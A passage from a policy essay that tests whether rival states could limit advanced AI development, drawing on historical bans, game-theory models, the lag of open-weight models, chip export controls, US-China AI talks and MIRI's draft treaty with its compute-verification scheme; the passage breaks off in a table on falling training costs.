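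He searched published history for possible cases in which people delayed or dropped a technology that had looked promising, and often inevitable, at the time. His list is unfinished and is not a random sample, and he does not compare it with a similar list of failed attempts at restraint. It can therefore show that restraint happens, but not how often attempts succeed.

Maas argues that such lists probably miss many cases, because weapons that nobody built and bans that everyone obeyed leave little trace. Historians may therefore underestimate how common restraint has been.

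However, some of his examples are doubtful. He includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which does not fit Enomoto's count of guns in the villages. He also lists the flying shuttle, which reached weavers only in 1733, after thousands of years of weaving, though nobody had decided to withhold it. Maas separates such delays from deliberate choices and says that many cases need more study. A government that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is too heavy and expensive shows little restraint.

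The military cases are still useful evidence about rivalry, because the superpowers often decided that a particular weapon was not worth the money or the danger, even when an enemy might build it. Maas thinks it was easier for one state to stop when a technology's development was long and uncertain, offered no profits along the way, and depended on one institution, and that public dislike also helped.

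### Which conditions mattered most

Five agreements are too few to give a reliable formula, especially since they are well known partly because they lasted. Other attempts failed quickly. At The Hague in 1899, Germany and other powers promised not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its enemies soon used gas too.

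The comparison between battleships and germ weapons suggests that detection matters most when governments strongly want what they have agreed to give up. Naval powers could limit battleships, which they valued highly, because each could see what the others were building. The germ-weapons ban had many more members but no way to check whether they complied. It therefore depended on members not wanting the weapons, and it failed to restrain the Soviet government, which wanted them very much. Embryo editing is closer to germ weapons in how hard it is to detect.

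Substitutes instead reduce the gain from cheating. An American security guarantee reduced South Korea's need for a bomb, just as a new coolant reduced the need for CFCs. When only a few companies or countries supply a technology, negotiators can concentrate on them, which makes detection and enforcement easier. This advantage may fade as the knowledge spreads, as Khan's sales of nuclear technology showed.

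Great powers can pressure weaker states into restraint, but this pressure cannot restrain the great powers themselves. Only the naval treaties directly limited the main military strength of the leading powers, and they collapsed when one of those powers chose to leave. This resembles Mokyr's coordination failure. An agreement can replace a common authority only as long as its members want it to, because it cannot stop a powerful member from leaving.

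### Agreements wider than any empire

A ban can hold without a single authority over every state. No government has ever ruled the world, so none has achieved the coordination that a worldwide technology ban would need, but governments can also coordinate by agreement. The Montreal Protocol covers more territory than any empire ever did and came much closer to stopping CFC production than the Ming court came to stopping private trade.

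Coverage is an incomplete measure of coordination, though. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members as the Montreal Protocol, but a state can sign it without giving up much if nobody inspects the laboratories. An agreement requires more of its members when they must give up something valuable and let others verify that they have. By that standard, the 1922 treaty between five naval powers may have achieved more than many treaties with 190 signatures.

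None of the five cases required countries to give up a technology that was useful throughout their economies. Each set a limit on a particular product or use and left the broader field open:

- The naval powers kept their fleets and their shipyards.
- Biologists can still grow dangerous germs to develop vaccines.
- Members of the NPT can build nuclear power stations.
- Refrigerators went on working with other coolants.
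- Doctors can edit the genes of patients, and American regulators approved the first such treatment using the CRISPR editing tool in 2023.

Separating forbidden uses from permitted ones made the agreements much easier for states to accept. It also created some of the hardest verification problems, because a vaccine laboratory or an enrichment plant can serve either use. A ban on the whole field would have been easier to check, but states would have had to give up far more. The early modern equivalent would have been a ban on all weaving machinery rather than on the ribbon loom.

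Fossil fuels are a better test of whether rival states can limit something that nearly every industry uses. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gases and faces no fixed penalty for missing it. The United States has announced its withdrawal twice. Governments can estimate one another's fuel use fairly well, so poor detection is not the main obstacle. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still higher in 2024 than in 2015. Emissions have fallen most where countries found other ways to produce the same energy. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after gas and wind had replaced most of its coal power.

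## The argument applied to AI, and the replies

Like fossil fuels, advanced AI could be useful to almost every industry, and armies want it too. Several prominent writers have argued that governments could not stop its development, however dangerous it might be. Their arguments rest mainly on two mechanisms from the European story, rivalry and the absence of a common authority.

### From Vinge to Amodei

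Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of the argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on machines more intelligent than people. He wrote that work on such machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation each bring such an advantage in business and war that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

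Vinge's claim goes further than the European history does. In the river story, the "someone else" was the eastern prince, who was happy to allow the mill. If every government is terrified, the "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a private group that hides. Vinge does not explain why frightened governments could not watch one another, and he mentions no past ban.

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar appeal to history in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. They define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology. They argue that almost every foundational technology, from ploughs to planes, became cheaper and spread widely, and they expect scores of states and other groups to race ahead with AI whatever regulators do. They call their first chapter "Containment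 Is Not Possible" but end it by insisting that containment must be possible, and they later propose ten steps towards it, including treaties.

The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely call a technology foundational unless it has spread. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, also mentions CFCs as an example of unforeseen harm, but governments later nearly eliminated them.

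The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He calls today's world semi-anarchic, by which he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and some people and governments will always act selfishly or worse. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but lists AI among the technologies that might be one.

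To show how rivalry could lead to disaster, Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that testing it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out for certain. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop without a means of enforcement. He would instead deny them advanced chips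 for a few years and let the democracies use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He doubts that this could work for longer, because the authoritarian countries would learn to make their own chips.

### Testing the argument step by step

These writers differ in their conclusions, but the historical argument behind them can be set out as follows:

1. Competition between rival states defeated past bans on useful techniques.
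2. AI is worth at least as much to a state that adopts it as those techniques were.
3. The world today is at least as divided as early modern Europe was.
4. Therefore, only a single authority over all states could make a ban on AI hold.

Rival states defeated many bans, but often slowly, as with French printed cotton. A similar delay might be enough for someone who wants time to make AI safe, though not for someone who wants to keep dangerous AI from existing anywhere. Bans also probably failed less often than the historical record suggests.

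AI may well be worth more to a state than any loom or printing press. Amodei estimates its economic value at trillions of dollars a year and expects its military value to be enormous. But a state that builds AI it can't control might destroy its own country, a risk that a prince did not take by allowing a mill. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that if AI would probably destroy the people who built it, no deep economic force pushes them to build it. She accepts that people might build it anyway if they misjudged the danger or expected the benefits to come long before the harm.

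The comparison also treats AI as a single technique. A limit on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, would leave governments and companies with older and more specialised systems, which could act as substitutes, as new coolants did for CFCs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses a proposal of this kind in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The proposal, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability and build AI tools instead. Carlsmith expects the world to lose more of AI's benefits this way than advocates of such proposals hope.

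The world has no common authority, and in some ways borders are now harder to seal. The AI researcher Nora Belrose warned in 2023 that scientists in a country with a ban could work remotely for laboratories abroad. Illegal laboratories could also rent computers in countries without a ban, and a finished AI system is software, which is much easier to smuggle than physical goods such as cotton.

Modern governments, however, can watch their citizens far more closely than the French crown could. Bostrom calculates that if constant camera surveillance cost about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. In his view, states' ability to monitor people at home is improving much faster than global governance. Weak policing, which helped defeat the cotton ban, may therefore matter less for AI, and disagreement between governments may matter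 more.

The conclusion does not follow even if the first three statements are true, because independent states can act together, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, and a single government can fail to enforce its own ban, as the Ming court did. The statements imply only that a worldwide ban would need the cooperation of every government able to develop the technology, whether out of fear, self-interest or obedience.

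Bostrom would answer that ordinary treaties are too unreliable when security is at stake. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiations are also slow, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. These problems are a good reason for governments to start talking before the danger is obvious to everyone. But they support a more dependable agreement at least as much as they support a single ruler.

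### Restraint without an emperor

Grace also challenges the idea that restraint is unusual. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning, even though they negotiated no treaty against it. Even minor obstacles can hold up something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people usually assume.

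The history of penicillin also supports the other side. Once the Second World War gave the Allies an urgent need for the drug, they were mass-producing it within a few years. Nobody had tried to stop its development before then, so the delay shows neglect more than restraint. Human cloning offers governments no obvious military advantage. Grace's examples therefore show that technologies do not develop automatically, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when rival powers badly want the same one.

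Matthijs Maas's survey of abandoned technologies is a stronger reply on this point, because it includes weapons that the superpowers chose not to build. Someone who shares Amodei's view could answer that AI, unlike most of those weapons, already earns money at each stage of its development.

A third reply is that one country's regulations can slow innovation in others. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) points out that no American nuclear power plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulation made new plants uneconomical. The industry stagnated while the rest of the economy grew, without the war, economic collapse or police state that someone told of this in 1978 might have expected. The rules applied only in the United States, but they seem to have slowed research elsewhere too, and countries that build reactors today still use types developed before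 about 1970.

The essay attributes this to the clustering of research in a few places. A cluster needs skilled people, capital, stable laws and the prospect of profit, and if regulators destroy it, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Copying is much easier, because the copier knows that the design works and can often hire people who have built it. The essay therefore predicts that governments will find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop an existing one from spreading. This usefully corrects the river story, in which the papermaker has already invented the mill when the prince bans it.

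But American rules did not stop nuclear power in other countries. France opened dozens of reactors after 1978, and China has built dozens more since 2000. American nuclear policy therefore looks rather like the French cotton ban, which damaged domestic production while foreigners kept producing. Utilities could also burn coal and gas instead, so the United States did not fall behind for lack of electricity. AI developers already work in more than one country, and much of what they know is public. The essay concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely and that finished systems are easy to transmit, but replies that most proposed rules target the hardware needed to train powerful models.

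### A game between two states

Whether rivalry forces states to develop AI depends on what they expect to happen if they do. Suppose that two states, West and East, each choose whether to develop a powerful new AI system. If both abstain, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one develops it alone, that state gains 4 and the other loses 4. If both develop it, neither gets ahead, and each loses 1 in wasted effort and added tension. In each cell below, West's score comes first:

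| | East abstains | East develops |
|---|---|---|
| **West abstains** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| **West develops** | 4, −4 | −1, −1 |

If East abstains, West does better by developing (4 rather than 0). If East develops, West still does better by developing (−1 rather than −4). The same is true for East, so both develop and end up worse off than if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation that Vinge and Amodei describe.

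Now suppose that any development carries a chance q of a catastrophe that costs each state 10, whichever of them caused it. The risk is the same whether one state develops the system or both do. A state that develops alone then gains 4 with probability 1 − q and loses 10 with probability q, so on average it scores:

4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q

This falls below 0 once q exceeds 4/14, or about 0.29. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too. The table gives West's average score for three values of q:

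| | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only West develops | 4 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Only East develops | −4 | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Both develop | −1 | −1.9 | −4.6 |

At q = 0.4, two states that trust each other can both abstain, and neither has a reason to develop the system alone. But mutual development is stable too. If West is sure that East will develop the system, West faces the risk of catastrophe anyway, and it does better by developing the system too (−4.6) than by abstaining (−6.4). Carlsmith compares this kind of situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and anyone who doubts the others does better to chase a hare.

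They need less trust when the danger is greater. At q = 0.3, West should abstain only if it thinks East is at least 91% likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 53% at q = 0.4 and 33% at q = 0.5. Inspections could therefore make a large difference when the danger is barely high enough to justify restraint.

Grace published a similar game in 2022, with different scores and a 50% chance of doom, and also found that each player should do whatever the other does. She stresses that the numbers are invented. The threshold of 0.29 is no more reliable, because it depends on the scores chosen. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, which seems reasonable for human extinction, the threshold would fall to about 4%. Grace reports that the typical machine-learning researcher surveyed at the time put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. If winning the race were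 worth 40 and the loss from a catastrophe were only 10, the threshold would rise to 80%.

The result also changes if each state's project carries a separate risk, so that two projects are more dangerous than one. With the original scores, a state should then abstain whenever q is above one third, even if it knows that its rival will go ahead, because the danger added by joining would outweigh the disadvantage of letting the rival race alone. Carlsmith makes the same point without these numbers, and it contradicts the claim that a rival's decision to race always justifies racing.

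Rivals may also be able to make each other safer. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one case, the best response to a rival who puts everything into speed is to put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace does not think the model is very good, and the result depends on the rival using the safety research, but it does show that racing is not obviously the best choice.

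### When the players disagree about the danger

These games all assume that both states know q. In reality nobody knows it, and the two states' estimates may differ widely. When they do, the state that sees less risk can lead the other to develop too. Suppose West puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and East puts it at 5%. East expects to score 3.3 by developing alone, so it develops whatever West does. West knows this and develops too, even though it believes there is a 40% chance of catastrophe.

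A binding treaty could still help them. Even at 5%, East expects to lose about 1.5 if both develop, so it would prefer a reliable agreement that neither will. But this assumes that a race leaves both sides worse off even without a catastrophe. A government might believe that AI will make every country richer and healthier. If each state expected to gain 2 when both develop AI without a catastrophe, it would want a treaty only if it put q above about 17%. Carlsmith considers this kind of disagreement worse than a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that dismisses the danger may not even want everyone to slow down.

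A limit on AI would depend more heavily than any earlier ban on a shared estimate of a danger that nobody has observed. Chemists could measure ozone, and generals had seen what poison gas did. Evidence that AI systems behave dangerously, or that they reliably do not, might therefore affect whether governments agree on a limit as much as any change in their relations would.

A country's expectations about its rival also affect whether the two cooperate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that this story is now undermining cooperation between the two countries. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will never cooperate may make that come true. Grace adds that if the United States would accept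 limits but holds back only because of China, China is well placed to propose them.

### The fear of an authority that could stop AI

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously are more afraid of giving anyone the power to stop it everywhere. Mokyr's heretics survived because no authority could silence them everywhere. An authority that could stop AI worldwide might also be able to stop a useful medicine, a rival political party or an unwelcome idea, and nobody could escape it by moving to another country. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, writing that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold there, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

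*Pause For Thought* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises an online debate about pausing AI development. Belrose argued that most treaties of this kind fail, and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. Her concern is partly technical, because people will need less hardware to build a dangerous system as computers become cheaper and training methods more efficient. Inspectors might begin with a few large computing centres and end up having to control laptops.

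The policy researcher David Manheim replied that treaties have often done some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Alexander thinks it "silly to worry about world dictatorships" because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or the terms don't work. He argues that voters who dislike AI might support a ban until it affected their own computers. If Alexander is right, Belrose has less reason to fear tyranny, but a permanent ban is also more likely to collapse.

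A narrow treaty also needs far less power than a world government. Bostrom says that his argument supports only the capacity to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled, and that governments could keep disagreeing about everything else. Inspectors with a right to enter certain computing centres would have no power over taxes, schools or newspapers. However, his argument also allows for something much closer to an empire than to a treaty, because he accepts that, for this purpose alone, one superpower strong enough to impose a limit in an emergency would be enough.

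Carlsmith favours preparing for restraint but considers the concentration of power one of its main dangers. The danger is greater if an agreement allows some research to continue, because somebody must decide who may do it. Whoever ran the only approved project could gain an enormous advantage. A complete halt would avoid that danger but would also stop the safety research that the extra time was meant to allow.

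A halt would also delay whatever good AI might do. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other catastrophe destroying humanity's future at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would end both dangers, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could achieve that each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Alexander is more worried about a long halt. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance of disaster or severe decline within a century at more than 50% if people never build it.

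How much power a ban would need depends partly on how long it has to last. Matthew Barnett expects an indefinite ban to require a worldwide police state, but according to *Muddling Along*, he thinks ordinary institutions might manage a 50-year pause. Most of the paper's historical examples lasted about that long. The paper argues that a police state would probably do no better over a thousand years, because any institution that lasts must persuade each new generation to keep it.

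## How divided AI development is, and what a global limit would need

In late 2026, the governments of the United States and China matter most for a worldwide limit on AI. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek follow some months behind. Early modern Europe had far more governments that might have allowed the ribbon loom when others banned it. But the United States and China are each other's main rivals, and what their companies build soon spreads to everyone else.

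### How close the competitors are

Researchers have most often measured the gap between closed and open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough guide to China's position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177.

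The research group Epoch AI reports similar figures in *Open-weight models*, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
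| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The general lag has stayed at three or four months for over a year, while both kinds of model improved a great deal. Four months is still a noticeable difference, which Epoch AI compares to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag is larger in hacking, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

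Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the gap between open and closed models might close. It uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. Open models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The task length of open models has been doubling every 3.9 months, and they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. However, Epoch AI's broader index showed no such narrowing between October 2025 and May 2026, so a forecast based on two fitted curves deserves little trust.

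The figures do not directly show how long it would take others to catch up if one country banned development. Companies have working models before they release them, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one. Followers can also train on the answers of the leading models, and they would lose that help if the leaders stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, made rough estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They thought that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. France kept its ban on printed cotton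 for 73 years with skilled competitors next door, but a government that feared losing a military lead would face pressure to lift a ban much sooner.

American officials already describe the competition as a security issue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

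### Moving people and computing power

Unlike the papermaker in the river story, who had to cross the river himself, an AI developer can stay at home and rent computers abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and some Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power as well. France had similarly extended its cotton ban to Avignon, but the American government has more leverage than France had, because the chips depend on American designs and tools.

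Companies can move as well. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government then opened a review of the deal. Gulf states with cheap energy and plenty of capital have attracted large data centres, including a campus in Abu Dhabi planned by OpenAI and several partners. Companies made these moves mainly for money, customers and electricity. No major country bans the development of frontier AI, so no developer has yet had to move to escape a ban, and nobody knows how many would move if a country imposed one.

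Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A government that wanted to host banned research could therefore gain a lot by attracting a few hundred of them. Pierre Bayle could continue his work after fleeing to Rotterdam with a desk and a willing printer, but an exiled AI laboratory would need thousands of specialised chips, enough electricity to run them, and a host prepared to defy the governments that had imposed the ban.

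### What crosses the border

Developers publish open-weight models on the internet, and each further copy costs almost nothing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology that could be used for harm. A company can add refusals to a model before releasing it, but it cannot force people to keep them in the copies they download.

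The capabilities that spread this way are useful to attackers. When the Firefox browser's developers fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The group had earlier found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. A ban on training new models would not affect the copies people already have.

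The leaks, though, are mostly of finished models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run and adapt it but cannot simply repeat the training. French printers were in a similar position when they could buy foreign prints but did not know the chemistry behind the colours. But AI developers publish many of their methods, and employees take others to new jobs, so missing knowledge limits copying less than it did for dyes.

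According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have applied only in the United States, so Kimi and GLM would have remained available from China, and American developers would have lost the right to compete with them.

Chips are easier to stop because they have to be physically moved, but smugglers have still moved a great many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before. Such wide uncertainty is a problem because inspectors would need to know where the chips are. The US government has also changed which chips it withholds. It now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's report as the most advanced chip China may buy. He said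 that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind, though as a defender of the policy he had a motive to think so.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Yet the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi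 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent expected the talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly explained who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after a warning. The channel could be valuable in a dangerous accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to build less.

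When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. That rule limits one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop it. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

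Xi has publicly taken the more cautious position, and Grace thought China was well placed to propose limits. But a government gives up little by calling for human control. If it offered to cap the size of its own training runs and admit foreign inspectors, that would be much stronger evidence that it wanted a limit.

Domestic laws differ too. In the United States, the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It had not become law by early December. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the largest models.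 China requires security assessments for many AI services before they reach the public. All three regulate how companies develop or sell AI, but none forbids them to build a more capable model.

CSIS sees an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety plans. This suggests that governments can adopt similar rules without a common authority, as guild towns once did. But this rule is mild, so a country loses little by adopting it before its rivals do.

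### What eighteenth-century rulers lacked

The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, whereas a competent carpenter could build a loom almost anywhere in early modern Europe. TSMC in Taiwan makes the overwhelming majority of these chips. It relies on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the special memory the chips need.

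A few governments can therefore restrict everyone else's supply. The United States and the Netherlands, which have no common ruler, have together kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years, although ASML would have liked the sales. This restriction gives China a strong reason to replace its foreign suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made working chips. The concentration of the industry might thus help to enforce a limit for some years, but it could not guarantee one for decades.

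Large data centres are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and the grid operator will know who is using the power. But a site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory, so these methods of detection would be less useful if dangerous models could be trained on small clusters.

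Governments can also exchange warnings within minutes, whereas a French minister waited days or weeks for a reply from a foreign court. Faster communication helps if a state is about to break an agreement and others want to respond together. It could not have made the French cotton ban work, because the Dutch knew what France wanted and preferred to sell cotton.

### The MIRI draft, step by step

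Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to use these advantages. It is meant to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades, while people keep using existing AI.

1. **Membership.** The United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of an executive council that governs it. Other powerful countries may join the council later. The coalition invites every state to join and offers security and access to AI infrastructure in return.
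2. **Training.** The draft measures the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. **Chips.** Members find their existing AI chips, track every new one, and move large collections into monitored sites. Nobody may keep chips with more than the combined power of 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
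4. **Research.** Members prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. They allow work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars.
5. **Outsiders.** The coalition denies AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stay out. If one of them works towards superintelligence anyway, members can use sanctions and then whatever other means they have to disrupt the project.

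The thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also want governments to act before such a model exists. Once it did, it could do harm whenever somebody ran it, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

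The rule about 16 chips supports the training limits. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half of its theoretical maximum at low precision, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate for one year's smuggling into China, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. The limits would therefore work only if inspectors missed few chips.

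The draft gives two governments far more authority than the rest of the world, somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty favours five nuclear states. However, it requires its two strongest members to give up something they value, which the nuclear states never had to do. The "other means" of stopping outsiders could include sabotage or military force. Those threats might deter a small country with a few thousand chips but would be much less credible against a nuclear power such as Russia.

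### How inspectors could check

The coalition would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of asking owners to register their chips voluntarily, because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding some. They also reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones. The danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, and a hidden stock remains just as powerful when the world total grows.

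Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access to the sites. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of this checking and reveal less about the owner's business.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described such a system independently in 2023. In his proposal, chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory. Developers keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights came about, and inspectors compare the two on a sample of chips. Sampling works surprisingly well if nobody can predict which chips the inspectors will choose. If 1% of the chips in a country took part in a secret run and inspectors checked 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

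1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The sampling calculation doesn't cover chips missing from the inspectors' list. A government that wanted to cheat would try to keep some chips off the list from the start, so the search for existing chips matters more than the sampling. The mechanisms inside the chips are also at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues warn that owners could get around them if nobody knew where the chips were.

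Research would be even harder to check. Inspectors would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. Relatively few people do this research, but they could work on an idea without a data centre until they needed to test it. This part of the agreement is more like the Index of Forbidden Books than the ban on printed cotton. Like the Index, it might push researchers into other subjects even if it missed many offenders. It would be less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, since the number of human experts would then matter much less.

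### Cheaper training and the shrinking limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C₀ operations today, it will need this many after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the proposed maximum, and shows how long 16 H100s would take to train it.

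| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
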